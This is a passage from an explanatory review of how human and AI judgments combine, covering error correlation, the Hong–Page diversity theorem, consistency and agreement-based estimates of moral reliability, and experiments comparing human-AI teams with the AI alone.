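Here H is the best forecast she can make from her own information, and γ is the largest covariance between her errors and the AI's that she considers possible. The fraction is the share of the variation in her forecasts that is noise. She can tolerate less shared error when her forecasts contain less noise. The largest reduction in squared error that this method can guarantee is the square of the gap between the two sides, divided by the variance of the AI's answers.

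Because she already knows how the AI's answers vary with her forecast, the condition simplifies. Even under her most pessimistic assumption, the AI's answers must vary more with the truth than with her forecast. Otherwise, the AI may mostly be repeating her mistakes. If she knew exactly how the AI's answers varied with the truth, the AI would help her whenever it added any new information.

The same mathematics applies, with the roles reversed, when a human's judgment is added to an AI's. If each judge's estimate is the truth plus noise, giving the human positive weight can improve on the AI alone only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the human's. At that limit, the human's Bates–Granger weight is zero. If the human's typical error is 1.5, the limit drops from 0.67 to 0.33 when the AI's typical error drops from 1 to 0.5. So as the AI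 improves, its overseers need stronger evidence that their errors are different from its errors.

The model requires the first judge's accuracy to be known. This assumption transfers badly to moral questions, because without an answer key nobody knows how accurate the AI is.

The paper also found positive error correlations in forecasting. The correlation was 0.963 between expert forecasters and GPT-5 on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and 0.216 between human forecasters and GPT-5-mini when predicting the results of 43 social science experiments.

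The first figure is hard to trust because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice what someone would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. A problem with the data or scoring may have inflated both judges' errors together. The second figure seems more believable, and it leaves much more room for a gain.

Changing the prompt made the error correlation negative in only one of 12 attempts. In that attempt, GPT-5-mini was told to be contrarian about the social science experiments, and the correlation fell from 0.22 to −0.34. Its predictions became less accurate, but combining them with the human ones reduced squared error by about 6% compared with the adjusted human predictions alone, up from about 3% with the original prompt.

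A correlation measured on one topic may also not hold for another. For experiments on attitudes to immigration, weights learned from the other topics gave about six times the squared error of weights learned on that topic. For experiments on how the framing of an issue affects opinion, the two sets of weights had almost the same error. Overseers who measured the error correlation on medical dilemmas would therefore have little basis for applying it to military ones.

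### Counting the same evidence twice

In all these results, a fixed rule does the combining. Often the human sees the AI's answer and combines the two herself, and she may not notice that they rely on some of the same evidence. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, the human and the AI each see some of a common pool of clues, and the overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that she already has. She weights the two estimates as if they were independent, so her expected squared error is

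1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The τ terms are precisions, which are one divided by the error variance: τ_A for the AI, τ_H for the human, and τ₀ for what was known before either judged the case. The first term is what her error would be if there were no overlap, and the second is the cost of the overlap. What happens as the AI improves depends on λ. With τ₀ and τ_H both set to 1, the best arrangement at each level of AI precision is:

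| Overlap λ | Human alone | Human assisted by the AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

When the overlap is below one half, most of the AI's evidence is new to her, so its advice always improves on her own judgment. Between one half and a second cutoff, which is 0.75 with these values, a weak AI makes her judgment worse because she loses more by double counting than she learns. That harm is small, raising her expected squared error by at most about 2% at an overlap of 0.67. Above the second cutoff, the assisted human is never the best choice. A strong AI can still improve on her unaided judgment, but the AI alone does better.

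In all three cases, the AI eventually does best alone. The model keeps the overlap constant as the AI improves, because it assumes that an AI drawing more clues from the same pool finds new and familiar ones in fixed proportions. At some point the AI has every clue that she has. Her estimate should then get no weight, but she still counts it. The AI overtakes the pair even before that point, because her double counting adds more error than her few remaining private clues remove. With little overlap, the AI must be much more precise to overtake the pair. At λ = 0.1, it does better alone only when it is about 5.7 times as precise as she is.

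A human who correctly allowed for the overlap between her errors and the AI's would never make the pair worse than the AI alone. The model is therefore an argument against letting her combine the judgments unaided. An explicit rule for combining them could avoid the problem if someone could estimate the overlap.

It isn't clear how much people neglect correlation when they use AI. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds a second parameter for how much the human trusts the AI. Kong and colleagues fitted it to data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. This help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o alone did better than the people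 it helped, and Kong and colleagues estimate that the right level of trust would have recovered about 2.6 points. The correlation in these data was too small to show clearly whether people were neglecting it.

Trusting the AI too little can even protect someone who ignores the overlap. In their model, a stronger AI can make such a person less accurate only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the weight she gives the AI relative to the weight it deserves. That threshold is 0.5 at full trust and about 0.86 at the level of trust they measured.

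## Does diversity of judgment make up for lower accuracy?

When the correlation between the judges' errors is unknown, the cautious rule is to follow the more accurate judge. A common objection is that a group needs people who think differently more than it needs the best individuals. People who raise it usually cite a theorem about problem solving that Hong and Page published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* in 2004. Hong and Page summarize the theorem as "diversity trumps ability."

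### The theorem

There is a finite set of possible solutions, each with a value, and exactly one of them is best. A problem solver starts from some solution and stops at the best one she can reach from there. Her ability is the average value she reaches over all starting points. In a group, each solver can start where the last one got stuck, and the group stops when nobody can move on. The theorem has four conditions:

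- No solver ever swaps a solution for a worse one.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, someone in the pool can move on from it.
- One solver in the pool has higher ability than all the others.

Hong and Page then draw solvers at random from the pool, with unlimited copies of each. They prove that, with probability one, there are group sizes at which a random group beats an equally large group of the best solvers from a bigger draw. A large enough random group almost surely includes every solver needed to get unstuck, so it always finds the best solution. The bigger draw includes so many copies of the top solver that the best group consists only of those copies. They all get stuck in the same places, so together they do no better than the top solver alone.

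*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example of how a weaker solver can help a stronger one. Suppose an AI and a human are improving a hospital's policy, and there are four possible drafts.

| Starting draft | Value | AI alone stops at | Human alone stops at | Both together stop at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | B | A | D |
| B | 50 | B | C | D |
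| C | 75 | D | C | D |
| D | 100 | D | D | D |
| Average value reached | | 75 | 68.75 | 100 |

From draft A, the AI gets to B and is stuck. The human turns B into C, and the AI turns C into D.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 solutions arranged in a circle, each with a random value up to 100. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 12 and moved whenever one of them led to a higher value. Groups of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.5, and groups of the ten best averaged 92.6, because the best solvers tended to use the same steps. With 20 solvers in each group, the groups of the best were more varied and the gap shrank to about one point.

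The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses the theorem to defend democracy. She argues that nobody can predict which problems a country will face, or whose way of thinking it will need to solve them, so the safest course is to include everyone. *Revisiting Plato's Cave* (Landemore and Sakai, 2024), a conference draft, describes how she extends the idea to "numbers trump ability" by assuming that adding people is the easiest way to add diversity.

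### Is the theorem trivial?

*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson 2014) shows that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated. If two solutions have equal value, one solver may swap the first for the second while another swaps them back, so they go back and forth without making progress. Assuming that no two solutions have the same value fixes the problem.

Her larger complaint is that the repaired theorem is trivial. Its assumptions imply that the whole pool always succeeds and that the best solver sometimes fails, so the pool does better. She illustrates the role of the copies with a pool of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost surely include all six, and 10,000 rolls will include at least fifty copies of the best one. The comparison is then between a group containing all six and fifty copies of one of them. This is very different from choosing fifty employees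 from a list of applicants, where each person can be chosen only once.

Landemore and Sakai reply that every theorem, including Condorcet's jury theorem, has a conclusion contained in its premises, and that the result can still surprise people who trust experts. Their reply addresses the charge of triviality but not the complaint about hiring. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, argues that Thompson misunderstands how social scientists use mathematics, though he finds value in her point about randomness.

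Thompson reran Hong and Page's simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible on their own measure, and these did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the random groups owed their success to randomness, which often improves algorithms. But the measure compares step lengths position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) instead chose groups that covered as many step lengths as possible, and these clearly beat the random groups. So Hong and Page's defenders seem to be right that variety explained the random groups' success.

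### When ability wins

Grim and colleagues also reproduced the original result, with nine random solvers beating the nine best in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. But they found that the best solvers on one set of random values had no advantage on another. These solvers were lucky rather than expert, since an expert should also do well on new problems of the same kind.

They then gave neighboring solutions similar values by assigning random values to points spaced a few steps apart and drawing straight lines between those values. When the average distance between these points was more than four, the nine best solvers beat nine randomly chosen ones. The margin was small but consistent (0.760 against 0.756 at a distance of six). At about the same distance, a solver's score on one problem became a good predictor of her score on another.

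Other details of the model also changed which group won. A wider choice of step lengths favored the random group, and so did having everyone search at once and continue from the best solution found. Smaller groups favored the best solvers.

Landemore and Sakai reviewed eleven studies of the theorem and related models. All eight simulation studies found that diversity beats ability on unpredictable problems, though one also included a model in which it didn't. On predictable problems, ability usually did as well or better. The review also reports that Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Democracy*, found mixed groups to be best on more predictable problems. The best nine-member groups had only one or two randomly chosen members if the solvers took turns, but about half if they searched together. Reijula and Kuorikoski are more skeptical, concluding in *Modeling cognitive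 diversity in group problem solving* (2022) that two of Hong and Page's models can't reliably show when diversity beats ability.

An AI that is right 90% of the time across a wide range of moral questions is an expert in Grim and colleagues' sense. The simulations with predictable problems are therefore the better comparison, and in those a less able human would gain no general advantage from judging differently.

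### Do moral questions meet the conditions?

The theorem doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, a finding the review credits to a 2015 paper by Weymark. If there are only two answers, a solver who can move on from the wrong one must arrive at the right one, and she never leaves it. She therefore always finds the best answer, which the theorem's second condition rules out. So the theorem can apply only to open questions, such as which policy a hospital should adopt.

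Even then, everyone must rank the solutions in the same way. *Can scientific communities profit from evaluative diversity* (2025) notes that models of scientists solving problems together usually assume that scientists with the same evidence agree on how good each approach is, and argues that real scientists may disagree. Moral disagreements are often like this. If the AI thinks scarce doses should go to whoever arrived first and the human thinks they should go to whoever benefits most, each will think some of the other's improvements make the solution worse.

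The drafting example shows how one human error can make the pair do worse than the AI alone. Suppose the human wrongly thinks draft A is better than draft B, and everything else stays the same. Whenever the AI changes A to B, she changes it back. In Romaniega's version of the model, such a loop ends the search, and the group keeps the draft it had before the loop began. The pair then averages 68.75, while the AI alone averages 75. He uses the same kind of loop to prove an opposite theorem, in which a diverse group does worse than a less diverse but error-free one because one member misjudges one solution. He claims only that the assumptions determine which group does better, not that his theorem describes society.

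Landemore's defense is that deliberation weeds out bad contributions, so extra participants do little harm. Romaniega objects that she assumes this rather than showing it. Deliberation does correct some moral mistakes. Someone who misread "rats" as "stray cats" will accept the correction at once, and if a colleague points out that a nearby hospital has a spare dose, everyone can see that asking for it is better than refusing a patient. But a meeting of slaveholders would probably not recognize abolition as the better policy if someone proposed it.

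The theorem's reasoning is most convincing when the hard part is thinking of an option or noticing a fact. A human who is worse than the AI at choosing between options might still be useful for suggesting them. When both already know the options and disagree about how to weigh them, their difference does not guarantee that the pair will do better than the AI alone.

### Averaging two estimates

Page, in *Making the Difference*, separates problem solving from prediction and claims that diversity helps with both. For prediction, he and Hong have an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

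squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

The spread is the average squared difference between the estimates and their average. The identity follows because each judge's error equals the error of the average estimate plus the difference between her estimate and that average. When we square these errors and average them across judges, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the average sum to zero.

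With one AI and one human, let A be the AI's error and H the human's. Their equal average beats the AI when

(A² + H²)/2 − spread < A²

or, rearranged,

spread > (H² − A²)/2

So the spread must be more than half the gap between their squared errors. Suppose the right answer to a graded question is 6, and the AI says 7:

| Human's answer | Average | AI's squared error | Human's squared error | Half the gap | Spread | Squared error of the average |
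|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

If the right answer is 6 and the AI says 7, a human who says 4 is twice as far from the truth as the AI, but their average, 5.5, is closer than either of them. If the human says 9, the average is 8, which is further from the truth than the AI's answer. Averaging beats the AI exactly when the human's answer is between 3 and 7. More generally, when the human is less accurate than the AI on a question, averaging helps only if she errs in the opposite direction and by less than three times as much.

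Seeking out disagreement for its own sake would be a mistake. Romaniega points out that the spread and the estimates' average error both depend on the same estimates, so changing one usually changes the other. If the human who says 9 says 11 instead, the spread rises from 1 to 4, but the squared error of the average also rises, from 4 to 9.

Anyone can measure the spread between the human and AI judgments without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show whether averaging them will help. Suppose the right answer is 6 and the AI says 7, for a squared error of 1. A human who says 10 produces the same spread as one who says 4. Averaging the AI's answer with 10 gives 8.5 and raises the squared error to 6.25, while averaging it with 4 gives 5.5 and lowers the squared error to 0.25.

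The condition also applies to averages over many questions. For the earlier pair with typical errors of 1 and 1.5 and a correlation of 0.3, the average spread is 0.59 and half the gap is 0.625. Because the spread is slightly smaller, a plain average of these two judges did slightly worse than the AI alone.

### Several humans and several copies of one model

Thompson's objection that nobody can clone a job applicant has less force when the best solver is an AI, because its owner can run many copies. The copies could divide up the work, and they may give different answers if the model has some randomness. But they will tend to get stuck in the same places because they have the same training. The theorem's comparison between a varied group and copies of the best solver is therefore more realistic for AI than for people.

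Suppose each copy has a typical error of 1, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging five copies gives an error variance of 0.92, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 0.90. As in the earlier panel, each human has a typical error of 1.5, and the humans' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and 0.3 with each copy's errors.

Now combine the two groups, giving the copies' average half the weight and the humans' average the other half:

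| Number of humans | Humans alone | Equal mix with five copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 0.79 |

One human makes the result worse than the 0.92 from the copies alone, but two humans improve it because their mistakes partly cancel out, while the copies' mistakes mostly don't. The equal mix helps only if the correlation between a human's error and a copy's is below 0.17 with one human and below 0.47 with five.

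Voting rules also need to account for the similarity between copies of an AI. One AI that is right 90% of the time and four humans who are each right 80% of the time reach 95.7% accuracy with the best weights, if their errors are independent. But if five copies of the AI always agree and each gets an equal vote alongside the four humans, they win every majority vote, and accuracy falls to the AI's own 90%. The copies should therefore share one vote, weighted by the log-odds of the AI's accuracy.

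## How can moral reliability be estimated without an answer key?

Weighting an AI's vote by its accuracy requires a record of its right and wrong answers, which is rarely available for moral questions. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes, such as testing whether a judge gives the same answer twice, asking people to rate its reasoning, or measuring how often it agrees with other judges. How well these substitutes measure reliability depends on what "correct" means.

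### Accounts of correctness

Suppose a correct verdict is one that matches a moral fact. Nobody can look up the moral facts, but checking a judge's verdicts for contradictions is a partial test of reliability. Two contradictory verdicts on the same question can't both be right, so a judge who gives both has made at least one mistake.

If "correct" instead means what people would conclude on informed reflection, researchers can partly test a verdict by informing people and asking them again. US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote in 1976 that most Americans lacked the information to judge the death penalty and would reject it if better informed. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* reports that a study that year confirmed his hypothesis. The same procedure could produce an answer key for a sample of moral questions, though each question would take a lot of time.

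It would also require the informed people to agree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. It describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give ethical advice from a professional ethicist's verdicts. The program needed one definite answer for each training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. A test of such a program shows how well it predicts its trainer, who may be wrong.

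*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* defends a third account, on which a moral judgment is mistaken if it results from ignorance, forgetfulness, confusion, intense emotion or bias. Its example is a transplant surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to choose which patient receives a kidney. He is half asleep, can't review the charts, and presumably likes some of his patients more than others. Most people already criticize their opponents for this kind of distortion, so they wouldn't reject the standard. Researchers can also test for some of these errors directly, by changing a detail that everyone considers irrelevant, such as a patient's height, and seeing whether the verdict changes. But a judge who passes every such test may still be wrong about how much the relevant details matter.

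The paper proposes using AI to predict what people would conclude without these distortions. That could help a hospital, but it can't show whether the AI is a reliable judge. If the same AI both makes the predictions and gives the verdicts, its score will be close to perfect no matter what mistakes it makes.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that outside extreme cases there is no attainable moral ground truth. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, and different ways of combining their opinions give different answers. Snoswell and colleagues would instead test whether a judge is reasonable: whether its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. If both answers to a question are acceptable, neither judge can be wrong, so reliability has meaning only for questions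 where at least one answer is unacceptable.

Researchers have mostly not followed this advice. Of the 69 papers in their survey, 52 scored models against a reference standard, 28 tested the models' consistency, and 27 assessed the quality of their reasoning.

### Consistency

If a judge answers the same yes-or-no question twice and changes its answer, exactly one of the two answers is right. So if it changes its answer on a share d of the questions, its average reliability over the two rounds is at most

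1 − d/2

This upper limit on reliability holds under any account of correctness, as long as each question has one right answer that stays the same. There is no matching lower limit, because a judge who never changes its mind could be wrong every time. Reliability can't be calculated exactly from consistency, because a judge with a settled mistaken view will repeat the mistake. If errors were instead independent each time a question was asked, a judge who is right 90% of the time would repeat its answer on 82% of two-answer questions (0.9² + 0.1²).

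Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how consistent people are. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, based on eight features such as life years gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. The same six appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

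Between 6% and 20% of answers to the repeated cases differed from the person's most common answer. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly split. A smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), had used the same kind of kidney cases over as many as ten sessions. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports 10–18% variation in that study for certain repeated cases.

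If each case has a right answer, people who depart from their usual answer to a case 20% of the time are right about it at most 80% of the time. A 20% departure rate is worse than it sounds. Someone who tossed a coin at each of six presentations would depart from her most common answer only about 34% of the time, since six tosses usually don't split evenly.

Some of these changes may not be errors, though. A person who thinks two patients have equally strong claims can choose either without making a mistake, and people's answers were least stable on the cases they found hardest. Other people may have changed their answers after reflection, in which case their later answers are better than their average. Keswani and colleagues found that some people used fewer features over time, while others varied with no clear pattern. They warn that choices alone can't show why someone changed her mind.

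Models can be tested in more ways, because a researcher can ask them thousands of versions of a question. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. Another model then rewrote the posts while keeping the conflict the same.

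| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same post again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A minor detail, such as the weather, or one sentence added or removed | 7.5% |
| The point of view, such as retelling the story in the third person | 24.3% |

Changing the point of view made a large difference, while the minor edits made little difference beyond the models' ordinary variation. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and judged that all of them kept the original moral conflict. If the right verdict also stayed the same, the models' average reliability across the original and retold versions was at most 88%.

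The format of the request mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the instructions or asked for the explanation before the verdict, verdicts matched across formats only 67.6% of the time, which caps average reliability at about 84%. The test used equal numbers of cases for each of four verdicts, so it probably included more contested cases than the forum as a whole. The models were least stable on cases where they blamed nobody, some of which may have more than one acceptable verdict.

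These figures don't show whether people or models are more consistent. The people chose between two patients and saw the same facts each time, while the models chose among five verdicts and saw rewritten stories.

A more consistent judge can still be the less reliable one. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers asked two models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, which diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and no 30.7% of the time, and otherwise gave no clear answer. o1-mini answered yes 99.2% of the time and never answered no. If pulling the lever is right, o1-mini is by far the more reliable of the two on this question. If it is wrong, GPT-4o is more reliable, because it gave the right answer 30.7% of the time and o1-mini never did.

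### Rated quality of reasoning

Many studies ask people to rate moral advice without telling them who wrote it. In a 2025 study of this kind, Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate. The two sets of advice did not differ significantly in rated nuance.

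Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, note that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of those columns. Their own study tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that appeared after its release, and gave the model one sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match. Members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy rated the advice. On a seven-point scale of usefulness, the AI's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's, a difference that chance could easily explain. When raters had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them for this to be statistically significant.

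These ratings measure how good the advice seems, and people can find bad advice persuasive. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues showed people both pieces of advice. When labels identified who wrote each piece, 53.2% preferred the human's advice, compared with 46.3% without labels. Both conditions used the same set of dilemmas and advice, so the difference reflects the labels, not the quality of the advice.

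Style can also influence raters. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by university undergraduates, and preferred GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to the model's writing style.

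Estimates of moral reliability also depend on which cases are used. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of answers to moral scenarios on five points, such as which answer better identified the morally relevant features. On 12 scenarios from published research, all six AI models did as well as ordinary people or better. But on 12 new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant ones, three of the six did worse than ordinary people at identifying the relevant features.

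In the second experiment, raters judged professional philosophers' answers no better than those of ordinary people. Perhaps philosophers are no better at these questions, or perhaps the raters, who were members of the public, couldn't recognize better answers. Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several human answers to each scenario, so the typical person would probably have scored lower.

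A more detailed approach is to have experts list in advance what a good answer should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 people with training in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. A criterion might require the answer to mention a certain affected person or weigh two particular considerations. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

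Among the 14 models in the study, the best satisfied 65.1% of the criteria about weighing considerations logically, and the worst satisfied 26.9%. All of them did better at avoiding harmful recommendations, with scores between 72.0% and 85.5%. A model's moral reasoning score had almost no correlation with its scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, so those scores can't substitute for it. The moral reasoning scores also partly reflect length, since smaller models often did better by spelling out more of their reasoning.

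One of the *MoReBench* checks shows why such scores can't measure reliability. For 30 dilemmas with two possible actions, one group of experts wrote strong arguments for one action and a second group did the same for the other. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. This is the intended result, because the test was designed to be neutral between defensible conclusions. But if each dilemma has a right answer, half of the 60 arguments support the wrong one, and they scored as well as the rest.

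A low score is still a useful warning. One model overlooked the patients when it considered whether to use AI in mental health care, and a judge who overlooks the people most affected will probably reach some wrong verdicts. But turning such scores into a reliability estimate requires knowing how often answers with a given score are right, and that requires an answer key.

### Inferring reliability from agreement

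In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate the error rates of several judges from their answers alone, using the example of doctors who had assessed the same patients. The idea is that independent judges who are usually right will agree with each other more often than judges who are often wrong.

For three judges and yes-or-no questions, the calculation is short. Let judge i be right with probability pᵢ, whether the true answer is yes or no, and let the judges' errors be independent. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

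agreement between 1 and 2 = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now define c₁₂ as twice this agreement rate minus 1, which is 0 for judges who agree half the time and 1 for judges who always agree. Multiplying out gives

c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give c₁₃ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₃ − 1) and c₂₃ = (2p₂ − 1)(2p₃ − 1). Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels judges 2 and 3, which leaves

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

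Every term on the right side of the equation comes from counting how often the judges agree. Taking the positive square root assumes that judge 1 is correct more than half the time.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and two humans are each right 80% of the time. The AI agrees with each human on 74% of questions, and the humans agree with each other on 68%, so the c values are 0.48, 0.48 and 0.36. For the AI, the formula gives 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8, so p = 90%. The same steps give 80% for each human. This wouldn't work with only two judges, because 74% agreement also fits two judges who are each right about 85% of the time.

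The method fails when judges share errors. Say two AIs and a human are all right 80% of the time. The human errs independently, so she agrees with each AI on 68% of questions. The AIs share many of their errors, as models with similar training tend to, and agree with each other on 90%. The c values are 0.8 for the two AIs and 0.36 for the human with either AI. Then

AI: 0.8 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 0.8, so p = 95%

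human: 0.36 × 0.36 / 0.8 = 0.162, so p = 70%

Three equally good judges now appear to be two excellent ones and one mediocre one, because the formula underestimates the human's accuracy by ten points. Out of 100 questions, the AIs are both right on 75, both wrong on 15, and split on 10. The human disagrees with them on 27 of the 90 questions where they agree. She is wrong on 15 of those 27 and right on the other 12. The formula treats the AIs' agreement as strong evidence that they are right, so it counts nearly all 27 as her mistakes and gives her an error rate of 30% (27 out of 90).

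The error grows as the AIs become more alike:

| How often the AIs agree with each other | Estimate for each AI | Estimate for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (independent errors) | 80% | 80% |
| 80% | 89% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 68% |

In the bottom row, the two AIs are in effect one judge, and the human's estimated reliability is just how often she agrees with it.

In practice, the human may share some errors with the AIs too. If all three judges were right 80% of the time and their errors had the correlations that Shi and colleagues measured (0.60 between models and 0.41 between people and models), the formula would give 93% for the AIs and 86% for the human. It would overestimate all three judges and still make the AIs look more reliable than the human.

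Estimates like these can lead to worse decisions. If votes get log-odds weights based on an accuracy of 95% for each AI and 70% for each human, seven humans would have to disagree with the two AIs to overrule them. If the humans' errors are independent, two should be enough, because two humans who agree have odds of 16 to 1 of being right, while two AIs who agree have odds of only 5 to 1. For a panel of two AIs and two humans, using the wrong weights lowers accuracy from 89.6% to 83%.

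With a second human in the data, we can detect that some judges share errors, but not which ones. Suppose the two AIs agree on 90% of questions and every other pair of judges agrees on 68%. These rates fit four judges who are each 80% reliable, if the AIs share errors and the humans don't. They fit equally well if the AIs are 95% reliable with independent errors, and the humans are 70% reliable and share errors with each other. Choosing between these explanations requires information beyond the agreement rates.

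A milder version of the same problem arises when judges find the same questions hard. If three judges are always right on the easy half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the hard half, each is 80% reliable overall. The formula estimates 86% for each, even if the judges never influence one another.

A mistaken moral opinion that all the judges share is even harder to detect. Suppose three judges all accept that doctors should hide a terminal diagnosis from the patient, and each departs from this view by accident in 10% of cases. The formula rates all three as 90% reliable, but if the opinion is mistaken, they are right only 10% of the time.

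### Checks from outside

Consistency tests can sometimes show that a reliability estimate is too high, even without an answer key. Suppose the formula rates an AI as 95% reliable, but the AI changes 24% of its verdicts when someone retells the story from another point of view. If the right verdict is the same for both versions, the AI's average reliability across them is at most 88%, so the 95% estimate must be too high for at least one version.

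A small answer key would help more. If an AI's true reliability is 80%, its score on 100 questions would usually fall within about 8 points of that, which is enough to rule out 95%. The questions have to be of the same kind as the ones the AI will decide, and the answers can't just record majority opinion. They might come from cases where a disputed fact later came to light, such as whether a patient had consented, or from a panel of people who get the full facts and much more time than the original judges had.

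Such a panel could begin with the 27 questions on which the human disagreed with both AIs. If it judged these correctly, it would find that she was right and both AIs were wrong on 12 of them. Each AI is also wrong on about half of the 10 questions where the AIs split, so each makes at least about 17 errors in 100 questions. Each is therefore at most about 83% reliable, far below the formula's 95%.

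The panel would still miss the 3 questions that all three judges got wrong, because nobody disagreed on those. To find them, it would also have to review some of the 63 unanimous verdicts, and a random sample of 20 would have about a 69% chance of including at least one. The panel would then recognize the error only if its members hadn't made the same mistake, so they should judge each question before seeing the AIs' answers and come from a wider range of backgrounds than the overseers they are checking.

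## Have human-AI combinations beaten the AI alone in experiments?

Moral questions rarely have an answer key, but many other questions do, and researchers can use those to score a human, an AI and a combination of the two on the same items. In theory, a less accurate human can improve on an AI if the two make different mistakes and someone can tell which of them to believe. Experiments show how often both conditions hold.

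### People who take an AI's advice

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, that scored people alone, the AI alone and the two together. These experiments yielded 370 comparisons. To compare results across different tasks, the paper uses Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.5 means that the combination scored 5 points lower on average.

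| Comparison | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices among set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
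| The same, for open-ended work such as writing | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

AI help usually made people more accurate, but the average combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. The fourth row is the relevant one for an AI that outperforms its overseers. In those experiments, the combination scored 0.74 above the human alone and 0.54 below the AI alone, so the typical team's score was a little over halfway from the human's to the AI's.

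In more than 95% of the combinations, a human saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust it. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs for different tasks. When classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with the AI's advice 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI's advice 69%.

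The hotel result is about what we would expect if people had no idea when to overrule the AI. Someone who stuck to her own answer in a random 22% of disagreements would lose 22% of the 18-point gap between the AI and the people, or about 4 points, and score 69%.

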